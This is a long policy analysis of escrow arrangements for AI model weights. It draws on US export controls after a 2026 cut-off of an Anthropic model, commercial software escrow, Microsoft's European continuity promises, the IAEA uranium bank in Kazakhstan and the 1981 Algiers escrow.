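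According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule did let companies with headquarters in the most trusted group of countries keep weights in many other places, if their data centres met strict standards for digital and physical security, staff vetting and supply chains. An international organisation or a neutral foundation would not obviously have qualified.

Open weights were exempt from the licence requirement, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A developer could have published the weights of a more powerful model without a licence but would have needed one to give the same file privately to a custodian. Beneficiaries would have had the least reason to want the closed models that could be deposited without a licence.

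None of this was enforced. The Trump administration told BIS staff to ignore the rule in May 2025, but BIS did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, in a rule mostly about chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rescission also removed the entry for model weights from the control list (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

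With that entry gone, a developer could probably send weights to a custodian in a friendly country without a licence, unless BIS had sent a letter forbidding it. BIS could send one as soon as it heard of the plan. In July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. A developer that applied for a licence to make a deposit might therefore have to satisfy those three departments as well as the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS and could block the deposit alone.

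The November rule could also affect whether a beneficiary can run a released model. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. A government in one of those countries might obtain the model and then have to wait for a US licence before it can import the chips to run it.

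### Making the deposit before the quarrel

The June order came three days after the launch, so a custodian that received new models every quarter would probably have been holding an older one. To be sure of having Fable 5, it would have needed the weights by launch day. Under the voluntary framework, US officials might be testing a model in the weeks before its release, which would give them a convenient time to object to the deposit.

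A copy already abroad would have been safer, though still subject to American law. Lutnick's letter covered re-exports to any destination. He addressed it to Anthropic, so a foreign custodian might have argued that it bound only the company, but BIS could then have written to the custodian too. The November rule shows that such controls can reach later holders, since it applies to chips already outside the United States if their use changes, even when the current holder had no part in the original sale.

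An advance licence would help with the first shipment, but US law does not appear to let the Commerce Department grant an irrevocable one. Under section 750.8 of the regulations, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A promise in the licence that no later order would affect the deposit would therefore give little protection.

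Congress could make a firmer promise. The Berman Amendment already bars the president from using the main US sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to restrict "informational materials", as the Harvard essay notes. The amendment does not cover the export control statute that Lutnick used, but Congress could write a similar protection for escrow deposits. A later Congress could repeal that protection, but an official could not override it by letter.

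Without such a statute, a beneficiary would have to rely on the copy's location. If the weights, the key and the software to run them were all abroad before the dispute, an American order could forbid the release but could not physically prevent it. The custodian would then have to decide whether to defy the United States, and its host state would have to decide whether to let it. They might face penalties like those in the November rule. BIS lists import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion of that rule, and trade blacklisting for the foreign firms involved. Even if the custodian released the weights, the developer would still have to obey the order and stop sending updates, so the beneficiary would get the last version the custodian had received.

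## Software escrow contracts and Microsoft's code store in Switzerland

Businesses have used escrow since the 1980s to protect themselves against the loss of a software supplier, as Ryan and Sweet explain in *Software Escrow* (2024). The supplier usually deposits the program's source code, the version that people can read and edit. Anyone drafting a weight escrow would probably start from a software escrow contract.

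### A three-party contract

Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) covers software that customers use over the internet, which is also how most people use a closed AI model. The software company is the depositor, its customer is the beneficiary and Escrow London is the custodian.

The company has 20 business days after signing to upload a complete copy of its software, and it must upload another after each new release. It also supplies the passwords and encryption keys, a description of the hardware and tools needed to rebuild the program, and the names of the people who know how it works. The company, but not Escrow London, warrants to the customer that all this is enough to use and support the product.

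The customer can ask for the deposit if the software company:

- materially fails to support the software, and does not put this right within 10 business days of a written complaint;
- cannot pay its debts or enters insolvency proceedings;
- closes down, or stops licensing or maintaining the software in material breach of the main contract; or
- transfers its rights to another firm that does not offer the customer similar protection within 60 days.

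A government order is not on this list. A customer could argue that a company obeying such an order has failed to support its software, but that argument fails if the main contract excuses a supplier that is obeying the law. A weight escrow would therefore have to list government orders explicitly.

To start a release, an officer of the customer sends Escrow London a formal declaration describing the default. Escrow London emails a copy to the software company, which has 10 business days to send "contrary instructions", a certificate from one of its officials stating that the default never happened or that the company has cured it. The official doesn't have to attach evidence. If no certificate arrives, Escrow London releases the deposit within another 10 business days. If one arrives, Escrow London keeps the deposit until both sides jointly tell it what to do or an arbitrator decides.

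Either side has 30 business days to ask for arbitration. Escrow London appoints the arbitrator, and both sides submit their documents within 10 business days. The arbitrator decides only whether a release condition existed when the company sent its certificate, and can do so without a hearing. The template sets no deadline for the decision.

Such a contract would be too slow for a sudden cut-off. Suppose a European ministry had held one for Claude Fable 5, with a government order counting as a failure of support. The ministry complains to Anthropic on Monday 15 June 2026, the first working day after the US order, and Anthropic has until 29 June to restore the service. The ministry then sends its declaration, and Anthropic has until mid-July to object. Anthropic actually restored the model on 1 July, before that period would have ended. In a longer cut-off, the release could have gone ahead,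 but only if Anthropic did not object, and a government that can order a developer to stop serving foreigners can presumably also order it to object.

A customer that receives the deposit may use it anywhere without paying royalties, but only to continue the service it was already receiving. The customer must keep the material confidential, and the software company still owns it. On similar terms, a ministry could run a released model but probably couldn't use it to train one of its own. To enforce that limit, the developer would have to sue a foreign government.

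Escrow London accepts very little risk. It has no duty to check the facts in anyone's declaration or to defend a lawsuit, its liability cannot exceed one year's fees, and it can resign for any reason on 60 days' notice. If somebody threatens to sue, it may hand the deposit to a court and leave the other parties to argue there. NCC Group, another British agent, limits its liability for negligence to £2.5 million in its *Terms and Conditions for Escrow Services* (2018). These terms are sensible for a firm that stores files for an annual fee, but in a weight escrow they would let the custodian resign when the supplier state first applied pressure, and the beneficiary would have almost no claim against the custodian.

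### Bankruptcy and section 365(n)

Bankruptcy is the classic reason for a software escrow, and in the United States a supplier's bankruptcy once threatened the customer's right to use the software. A bankrupt company, or the trustee who runs its affairs, may "reject" contracts it would rather not perform. In 1985 a company that had licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol rejected the licence. A federal appeals court allowed it, and Lubrizol lost the use of the process, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A software customer could have lost a program it depended on in the same way.

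In 1988 the US Congress reversed that result by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. A customer whose licence the trustee rejects can now keep its rights to the intellectual property. If the customer asks in writing, the trustee must hand over the material the contract promises and must not interfere with the customer's rights under the contract or "any agreement supplementary to" it. The customer has to go on paying royalties and cannot deduct its losses from them. It gets the software as it stood when the bankruptcy began, because the supplier no longer has to maintain or update it.

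Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) says that the supplementary agreements protected by this section should include source code escrows. *Bankruptcy of supplier*, a guide from Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, advises customers to state in the escrow agreement that it is a supplementary agreement. It also recommends pricing maintenance separately, so that the customer can stop paying for it if the supplier stops providing it. The law firm Finnegan warns that a customer cannot retain rights it never had. It recommends granting the source code licence when the parties sign, and postponing only its use until a release condition occurs.

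Release conditions based on the supplier's insolvency may not be enforceable in the United States. Ipso facto clauses, which end or change a contract merely because one party has gone bankrupt, are generally unenforceable under US bankruptcy law. A bankruptcy trustee could argue that releasing the source code on bankruptcy is such a change, at least before the trustee has rejected the licence. A condition based on failure to support the software is safer because it depends on the supplier's conduct rather than its finances.

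If an American developer went bankrupt, section 365(n) might protect a foreign government's licence to the developer's weights just as it protects a company's. But the section restrains only the developer and its bankruptcy trustee, so the Commerce Department could still forbid the transfer.

### Releases in practice

No escrow agent appears to publish figures on how often it releases a deposit, and few disputes reach court. Fieldfisher's *Source code escrow does it work* calls the cases "as instructive as they are rare" and discusses one from England, FilmFlex v Piksel.

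FilmFlex licensed the software for a video-on-demand platform from Piksel. It demanded the source code under the main services contract, and Piksel refused. According to Mondaq's summary of the case, Piksel argued that FilmFlex could obtain the code only through the escrow agreement, and that none of that agreement's release conditions had occurred. Mrs Justice Rose found no conflict between the two contracts. She held that even if they had conflicted, the individually negotiated services contract would have prevailed over the escrow agreement's standard terms. She ordered Piksel to instruct the escrow agent to release the code.

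The result is encouraging for beneficiaries because FilmFlex won without meeting any of the escrow's own conditions. A state would do well to put its right to the weights in both the main access agreement and the escrow contract, and to make sure the two match. But the case was not quick. Another judge ordered on 19 December 2014 that the trial be expedited, and the hearing still did not begin until 17 February 2015.

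How often deposits prove incomplete is also unknown, but contract terms suggest that agents have met the problem often enough to plan for it. Escrow London can demand a new deposit within 30 days if a test fails, and the software company then pays for the test. The customer checklist in Overly and Karlyn's *Source Code Escrow Agreements* includes a similar charge. NCC Group stops testing if a missing part makes it impossible to continue, but still charges its full fee.

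Anything missing from the deposit is hard to obtain after a release. Escode's *Please release my software escrow* warns that the agreement ends once the agent has processed a release, so the deposit must already contain everything the customer needs. After a cut-off, the developer's engineers might be forbidden to help a foreign government even if they wanted to.

### What a deposit of weights would contain

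The usual wording doesn't suit an AI model well. Escrow London asks for the materials required "to build the Product". An ordinary program is built by compiling its source code, which takes minutes or hours, but building a frontier model could mean training it again. A beneficiary state needs the finished weights.

Ryan and Sweet work for SES Secure, a company that sells escrow services. They write that an AI deposit needs both the code and the underlying data, by which they mainly mean training data. They never mention weights. Training data would help a state audit the model or train a successor, but the model can run without it. A contract drafted from their description could therefore secure the training data and omit the weights, which the model needs to run.

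A complete deposit would include at least the following parts.

| Part of the deposit | Why the recipient needs it | How a custodian could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They hold what the model learned in training | Check that every file arrived intact, then run the model |
| Model design and tokeniser (the program that turns text into numbers) | Without them the weights are only a list of numbers | Load the weights and ask simple questions |
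| Inference software and the programs it relies on | It runs the model on particular chips | Install it on an empty machine with no internet connection |
| Standing instructions and settings | They make the copy behave like the commercial service | Compare its answers with those of the live service |
| Safety filters | They block dangerous requests | Send requests that the filters should block |
| Hardware guide and engineers' names | The recipient has to buy the right machines and fix faults | Have outsiders follow the guide without help |

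Escrow London's template leaves the customer to obtain any licences for other companies' software after a release. A model's inference software usually relies on programs from the chipmaker, and if the chipmaker is also American, the supplier state could restrict those programs too. The customer state would need the licences and copies of the programs before any dispute.

### Testing the deposit

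Escrow agents sell tests of increasing depth. In the simplest, a file check, Escrow London confirms that it can open the files and that they contain no viruses. In deeper tests, an agent compares the contents with a list of what the program needs, builds the program on a clean machine, and finally runs the result beside the version the customer uses. Customers usually have to order the deeper tests separately. Even after testing software, NCC Group does not guarantee that anyone can make a working program from it.

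For weights, the custodian could begin by calculating a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash matches the one the developer supplied, the file arrived intact. But the developer could have deposited an older or deliberately weakened model and supplied that model's hash.

To detect a substitution, the custodian would have to run the copy and put the same questions to the live service. The answers would rarely match word for word, because models usually generate text partly at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the custodian would compare scores instead. If both copies are equally good and have an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, and a gap of two points would mean very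 little. With 10,000 questions the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, and the same gap would be good evidence that the deposited copy is weaker. If the live service also reports the probability of each possible next word, the custodian can compare those probabilities and needs far fewer questions.

The best test is a full rehearsal, in which the beneficiary's engineers install the model from the deposit alone, on chips their government owns. This would catch faults like the memory problem one user had with Kimi K3 on older Nvidia chips. The engineers would have to repeat the rehearsal when the developer deposited a new version, since its software might have changed too.

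All these tests except the hash check require the custodian to decrypt the weights, and every person and machine with access to the decrypted copy increases the risk of theft. The developer would also need any required US export licence before giving a foreign custodian the key for testing.

### Microsoft's promise to Europe

In April 2025 Microsoft offered European governments something close to a software escrow in case its services were cut off for political reasons. It promised to keep back-up copies of its code "in a secure repository in Switzerland". European partners would get the legal rights to access and use it if a court ever required Microsoft to suspend its services.

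The binding part of the promise is narrower. According to Microsoft's page about the commitments, an appendix to its data protection terms has obliged it since September 2025 to contest any order to stop providing cloud services to certain public bodies. These include the European Commission and government customers in the EU, the UK, the countries preparing to join the EU and the members of the European Free Trade Association. Private companies are not covered. The duty to contest an order doesn't oblige Microsoft to keep the service running if it loses. On continuity, Microsoft commits only to working with European partners, and says those arrangements are still being put in place.

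The most developed arrangement is with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that offers Microsoft's cloud software to Germany's public sector. In November 2025 Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft that would apply if sanctions restricted Microsoft's services in Europe. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) links the deal to US sanctions on an international court in The Hague. Delos gained the right to access and use the necessary Microsoft code in an emergency, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, and neither company appears to have published its text.

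Arvato Systems, one of the partners, operates the Delos platform and so had some reason to promote the deal, but its *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025) describes the deal as a "theoretical safeguard" with practical terms still to be settled. Delos carries only some of Microsoft's services, and moving a whole administration to it would take a long time. Arvato doubts that a complete move would be realistic unless the old service stayed available for long enough.

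The release conditions also differ. In the April announcement, the condition for releasing the Swiss code was that a court required Microsoft to suspend services. An executive overview from Microsoft gives a broader condition for Delos, which is met if a non-European government legally restricts Microsoft from serving a customer and Microsoft stops as a result. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would meet the Delos condition but not the Swiss one, because it came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, not from a court. Microsoft's duty to sue would bring the matter before a judge, but the customer could be without the service in the meantime.

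Microsoft has not publicly named a custodian for the Swiss copies. It wrote that "we will store" them, which suggests it meant to keep them itself, and it already runs data centres near Zurich and Geneva. If Microsoft is the custodian, the store is a back-up rather than an escrow, because the depositor and the custodian are the same American company. A US order forbidding Microsoft to hand over the code would also apply to the copies in Switzerland.

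It is also unclear whether the store exists. In February 2026, Microsoft's Swiss website still described it in the future tense. *One year on*, the company's progress report that April by Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, described the duty to contest orders and the partnership with Delos but did not mention a Swiss store. Microsoft may have built it and kept quiet for security reasons, but the public record does not give a government enough evidence to rely on it.

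Microsoft has since put more emphasis on software that customers can run themselves. In October 2026 it made an offline AI product available for customers' own hardware, according to Stanciuc's *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (2026). LeMagIT's *Microsoft intègre l’IA dans Azure en local* (2026) describes the new products as useful for keeping services running but says they do not resolve customers' exposure to US law.

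For existing customers of Delos and its French counterpart Bleu, the local cloud probably protects them better than the Swiss code store would. Both companies run Microsoft's software in their own countries with their own staff, so customers can keep using it without waiting for anyone to release the code. According to heise online's *SAP*, Delos has also said that Microsoft will give the German authorities the source code for all updates. A cut-off would then stop new updates but leave a working system, much as in Belfield's proposal for licensed local copies of a model.

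None of these promises mentions the weights of closed AI models. Microsoft sells access to many models that other companies developed, and it would presumably need those companies' consent to deposit the weights.

### The courts behind the contract

Commercial escrow works without much trust because the parties can go to court. Piksel had to instruct the agent because an English judge could punish Piksel for refusing. Under Escrow London's template, the winner of an arbitration can enforce the award in any competent court. A bankruptcy judge can stop a trustee from interfering with a customer's licence. When the Lubrizol decision left customers unprotected, Congress could change the law for both sides.

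A beneficiary state could sue an American developer in an American court, but the judge would have to apply American export law, including any valid order that caused the cut-off. Microsoft's promise to litigate still has some value, since US courts sometimes rule against their own government. The company points to four lawsuits it filed against the Obama administration and a Supreme Court victory during Trump's first term. But a foreign government would be relying on American courts to overrule the American government, possibly on a question of national security.

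No court has automatic authority over two governments, so they would have to agree in advance on who settles their disputes. If two companies threaten to sue, Escrow London can leave the deposit with a court clerk. In a dispute between a supplier state and a beneficiary state, the custodian would lose this option, because the clerk would work for one of them or for the host state.

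## The IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan

The closest existing parallel to a weight escrow between states is probably the Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) Bank, a reserve in eastern Kazakhstan. It belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power. If a member state can no longer buy fuel for its reactors, the agency can sell it uranium from the reserve. The supplier and the buyer may both be members of the agency, but neither controls the agency.

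### Why states wanted a reserve

Most power reactors need uranium in which an enrichment plant has raised the share of the isotope uranium-235 to between two and five per cent. Most states with reactors buy enriched uranium abroad, and the market generally works well, according to Harvey's *From Theory to Reality*. But some buyers fear that a supplier state will stop deliveries for political reasons. They could build their own enrichment plants, which would need only small changes to make uranium for a bomb.

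The fuel reserve has the same structure as the two-step game above, but the nuclear suppliers also wanted to stop other countries from building their own enrichment plants. The United States would have a similar reason to back a weight escrow only if it worried about other countries training frontier models.

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for a new system of assured fuel supply, and about a dozen proposals followed. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million of the investor Warren Buffett's money, on condition that governments added $100 million and the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, approved the plan. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) lists the pledges: about $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from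 Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The Board approved the plan on 3 December 2010.

Filling the store took another nine years. By the time of the vote, only Kazakhstan had offered to host it. The negotiations lasted nearly three and a half years. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, blames this on inexperience on both sides and on the agency's demands. The host-state agreement was signed in August 2015 and came into force in January 2017. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, in 32 cylinders from the French company Orano, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom supplied the rest that December.

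The full stock is 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says could power a large city for three years. Rauf counts it as three reloads (a reload is the batch of fresh fuel a reactor takes every year or two) and notes that the market supplies more than 380 reloads a year. The $150 million was meant to cover the purchase and the first ten years of operation, according to The Express Tribune's *Kazakhstan to host IAEA nuclear fuel bank to assist non-proliferation* (2015). An AI custodian could not take nine years to set up, because several generations of models would be replaced before it opened.

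### Protection inside Kazakhstan

The IAEA keeps the reserve in a store at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen (also called Ust-Kamenogorsk), and Kazakhstan charges it one euro a year for the store. Under the host-state agreement, published in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), the IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan's government, courts and parliament may not search, requisition or confiscate it. Kazakhstan also promises not to obstruct the uranium's storage or movement.

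Kazakh officials and plant staff generally need the consent of the IAEA's Director General to enter the store. They can enter without it for safety inspections, the plant's contracted work and emergencies, but the plant must record these visits and report them to the IAEA. The IAEA may install its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.

The agency therefore has strong legal rights but little physical control. Kazakh guards protect the site, a Kazakh company runs it, and Kazakh law applies unless the agreement makes an exception. If Kazakhstan refused to release the uranium, the IAEA could take the dispute to three arbitrators. Appointing them could take a year, because each side has six months to respond to the other's choice and the first two arbitrators have six months to agree on a third. The agency could also end the agreement for a serious breach with one year's notice, and Kazakhstan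 would then have to pay to move the bank abroad.

The agreement renews automatically every ten years unless either side gives at least a year's notice before the term ends. The first term ends on 31 January 2027. A custodian of weights would want a similar warning period, and preferably a second store already in use elsewhere.

Kazakhstan's experience may have made it more acceptable as a custodian for others. In 2026 it came up as a possible holder of Iran's uranium stockpile under a deal between Tehran and Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*.

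### Neighbours and suppliers

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the uranium has to cross another country to reach an ocean port. In June 2015 the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Rauf says it protects the agency's cargo from interference, restrictions and taxes in Russia. The nearest port, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail. A route through China to Shanghai was also under consideration in 2015, and when the stock was complete the IAEA thanked both China and Russia for their cooperation. Having two routes reduces each neighbour's power to block the uranium's exit. AI weights would be easier to move, since a courier can carry them.

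Supplier countries could have been a bigger obstacle, because some wanted the IAEA to ask their permission before passing their uranium on to a buyer. The agency's staff objected that a supplier could then block a release from the reserve as easily as it had stopped the original delivery. ElBaradei said in 2009 that the agency would buy only from sellers whose terms did not conflict with the bank's purpose.

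The model contract still requires buyers to respect any obligations the IAEA owes to the uranium's country of origin. A supplier's remaining influence therefore depends on the purchase contracts. Rauf complained in 2015 that the agency was citing confidentiality to deflect questions about its buying plans.

US control over re-exports of weights poses the same problem. But if a uranium seller insisted on a veto, the IAEA could look for another, because several countries enrich uranium and their product is largely interchangeable. A custodian that wanted Claude Fable 5 would have to get it from Anthropic, and the US government would have to allow it.

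### The release test

A state that wants fuel from the bank has to meet five conditions published by the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to one of its power plants.
- It cannot get the uranium from the market, another state or anyone else.
- The agency's latest report on safeguards, its system of nuclear inspections, has found that the state diverted no declared nuclear material.
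- The Board is not considering any problem with safeguards in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the uranium it receives.

The first condition is broad enough to cover a disruption to the "availability and/or transfer" of the uranium, so the buyer doesn't have to prove that there is a formal ban. A price dispute with a supplier should not qualify, though. At the signing in Kazakhstan, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, described the bank as cover for an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption" (IAEA, *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*).

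The second condition would be harder to apply to AI. One supplier's uranium can usually replace another's, so it is fairly clear whether a buyer has an alternative. If the United States withdrew a Claude model, it could argue that the beneficiary should use a Chinese open-weight model instead. The parties would need to agree in advance on how good a substitute has to be.

A state that passes the test must sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank before the uranium leaves. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor. It needs the IAEA's consent to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or send it to another country, and it may not use it for any military purpose.

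The Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not vote on it. Yudin's volume explains that a similar reserve in Russia also has no Board vote because the Board may include the states that cut off the buyer, and they could try to block the release.

### Who could stop a release

The Board can still stop a sale indirectly, because an open safeguards question disqualifies the buyer. Harvey thinks this leaves little room for abuse, since a majority of the Board could reject a false accusation. But the buyer is disqualified while the question is under consideration, and the Board might take months to settle it. A hostile supplier could block the sale during that time without proving anything, if it could keep the question on the agenda.

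The safeguards conditions also exclude some of the buyers most likely to be cut off. Suppliers might well refuse fuel to a country they suspected of trying to build a bomb, and an open investigation would then prevent it from buying from the bank as well. This exclusion makes sense for a body that wants to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A similar exception in a weight escrow could defeat its purpose, because the US government cited security as the reason for its June 2026 order. AI also has no established inspection system that could show whether a beneficiary had misused earlier models.

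Kazakhstan or a transit country could physically hold up a shipment, although Kazakhstan and Russia have promised not to. The buyer also needs a factory to turn the uranium into fuel for its particular reactor. The bank does not do this, so the company or government that controls the factory could still leave the reactor without fuel. A state that receives weights but cannot get the chips to run them would have much the same problem.

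The published conditions set no deadline for a release, but the notice period and shipping time give a rough minimum. The host-state agreement requires the IAEA to send Kazakhstan a list of goods at least 90 days before exporting them. The first delivery took four weeks to reach the bank from France. If a shipment out took as long, the uranium would arrive at least 118 days after the IAEA sent the list, and the factory would then have to make the fuel. Kazakhstan might agree to shorter notice, but the Director General would also need time to judge the request and settle the contract.

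A power company can often wait four months for fuel, because reactors go a year or more between reloads and buyers can keep a spare supply. But users of an AI model lose access as soon as it is cut off. The cut-off of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a custodian working at the fuel bank's pace would have released the weights only after it had ended.

### The right to enrich

Many developing countries distrusted the plan. Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and some early proposals would have required buyers to give up enrichment (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*). Yudin writes that some states without enrichment plants suspected the suppliers of trying to create a cartel. In 2010 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 countries, rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear work merely by calling it sensitive.

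Supporters responded by dropping the demand. The plan the Board approved stated that access to the fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle. Supporters also left out the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Harvey thinks they lost little, because strict conditions would have driven away the countries they hoped to attract.

The reassurance seems to have helped. In November 2009 the Board had approved the Russian reserve by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions. The 2010 plan passed by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela switched from opposing to abstaining. But the United States had also lobbied hard, countries had had more time to study the proposal, and three of the earlier opponents (Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia) had left the Board.

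An AI agreement might provoke the same objection if it asked states to give up training frontier models in exchange for escrow rights. The fuel bank relies on a weaker incentive. States remain free to build enrichment plants, but may decide that an assured supply of fuel makes doing so a waste of money. Harvey points out that a state can still pursue enrichment if it wants prestige or the option of building a bomb.

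### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps a larger reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. It finished stocking the reserve by the end of November 2010, and the agreement with the IAEA took effect in January 2011, 14 months after the Board approved it. Russia could move quickly because it already had the uranium, the site and the money.

| | Bank in Kazakhstan | Reserve at Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
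| Owner before release | IAEA | Russia |
| Who paid for the stock | Donors | Russia |
| Who decides on a release | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General |
| Price to the buyer | Full cost of restocking | Market price |
| Disputes with the host | Arbitration | Consultation only |
| How either side can leave | At the end of a ten-year term, or after a serious breach | At any time, on one year's notice |

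When the Director General requests uranium, Russia has to issue the export licences and deliver the uranium to St Petersburg. The IAEA takes ownership there and can transfer it immediately to the buyer. The claimant has to show a disruption that is not technical or commercial. According to Yudin, the agency would in practice consider a claim if some initial evidence supported it and no clear information contradicted it.

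A reserve of Russian uranium held in Russia is useful to a country that another supplier has cut off. If Russia stopped the deliveries, the country would have to rely on Russia to release the reserve, and the IAEA could do little about a refusal except hold consultations. A back-up copy of an American model kept in the United States would have the same weakness, though it would be quick to set up and would help if the developer went bankrupt.

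The agreement does have one feature worth copying. Russia promised in advance to license the export, and it must give at least a year's notice to withdraw that promise. An ordinary US export licence gives no such protection, but a treaty with a similar notice period would at least make it unlawful for the supplier state to withdraw permission during a short dispute.

Britain proposed a cheaper arrangement with no stockpile, which the Board approved in March 2011. According to the IAEA, the supplier state promises both the buyer and the agency that it will not interrupt deliveries. Harvey adds that the supplier must issue the export licences if the Director General certifies that the buyer has met its non-proliferation commitments. No court could punish a supplier that refused, but the refusal would look purely political. That might deter a government that cares about its reputation, but if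 the supplier refused anyway, the buyer would still have no fuel.

### An unused reserve

According to the Ulba plant, no country had asked for fuel from the Kazakh bank since it opened in December 2019 (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). No release appears to have been announced since that article.

This is not necessarily a failure, since the IAEA designed the bank to be used rarely, and its existence may discourage suppliers from trying to cut off buyers. But the simplest explanation is that buyers have been able to get uranium elsewhere. It would be stronger evidence that the bank works if a country dropped plans for an enrichment plant because of it, but such a decision would be hard to trace to a single cause.

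Because the bank has never been used, its release procedure is also untested under pressure. No Director General has had to rule against a powerful supplier, and Kazakhstan has not had to allow a shipment over a larger neighbour's objections. The bank is good evidence that governments can agree on release conditions and pay for a store, but it provides much less evidence about whether fuel would be released in a crisis.

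A mistaken release of uranium would also do less lasting damage than a mistaken release of weights. The agency can ration its fuel one reload at a time, reactors use it up, and inspectors can count what remains. Weights can be used indefinitely after release, and nobody could reliably count the copies.

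## The 1981 Algiers escrow and Iran's blocked money in Qatar

The fuel bank has never had to release anything in a crisis. Two deals between the United States and Iran better show what happens when a payment comes due between governments that openly distrust each other. In January 1981 Iran freed 52 Americans it had held since November 1979, and Algeria's central bank released several billion dollars of Iranian assets in return. In 2023 Iran freed five more Americans, and about $6 billion of Iranian money moved to Qatar, where it appears to have stayed since.

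### Fifty-two hostages and $7.955 billion

President Carter froze Iran's assets on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. After the two governments agreed to exchange the hostages for the money, they still had to settle who would go first. Whichever side did so risked the other keeping both.

Algeria had been carrying messages between them and agreed to stand in the middle. The terms are in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the documents attached to it, together known as the Algiers Accords. The exchange had five steps:

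1. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sold the US government securities it held for Iran. It sent the proceeds to the Bank of England in London, with Iran's gold and other securities. Iranian deposits in the overseas branches of American banks went there too.
2. The Bank of England credited everything to accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent.
3. Once the accounts held $7.955 billion, Algeria's central bank notified the governments, and Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately.
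4. The Algerian government certified in writing to its own central bank that all 52 had left Iran.
5. The central bank told the Bank of England where to send the money.

The transfer to London took place on 20 January 1981, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), an arbitration body that the accords created. The four parties signed the escrow agreement that day, and the hostages flew out of Tehran that evening.

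| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid into escrow in London, including 1.63 million ounces of gold valued at $0.94 billion | $7.955 billion |
| Sent to the New York Fed to repay loans from groups of banks that included American ones | $3.667 billion |
| Kept in escrow for other debts to American banks and for disputed sums | $1.418 billion |
| Sent to Iran | about $2.87 billion |

Iran received about 36 per cent of the money immediately. Nearly half went to repay its loans, which gave American banks a reason to want the deal to go through.

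### Three days to cancel

Either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice, but only until Algeria certified the hostages' departure. If the United States cancelled, Iran could still earn the money by getting the hostages out within those three days. If Iran didn't, or if Iran itself cancelled, the assets went back to the United States.

The notice period for withdrawing the money was longer than Iran needed to fly out the 52 hostages, so the United States could not take the money back at the last minute. A weight escrow could copy this by making the supplier state's notice period for withdrawal longer than a beneficiary needs to claim and receive the weights.

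The release test also left very little to argue about. In November 1980 the US government had given Algeria a list of the hostages' names, and Algeria only had to confirm that those people had left Iran. Algerian aircraft carried them out, so Algeria could see for itself that they had left. A false certificate would have been discovered within hours.

The Bank of England held the assets but acted on instructions from Algeria's central bank, which had to wait for a certificate from the Algerian government. Amending or cancelling the escrow agreement required the written consent of all four signatories: the US government, the New York Fed and the central banks of Iran and Algeria. Algeria's central bank kept its legal immunity and accepted no liability if the assets lost value. The New York Fed, a bank on the US side, agreed to reimburse the Bank of England for losses and expenses, whereas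 commercial escrow agents protect themselves by capping what they will pay and reserving the right to resign.

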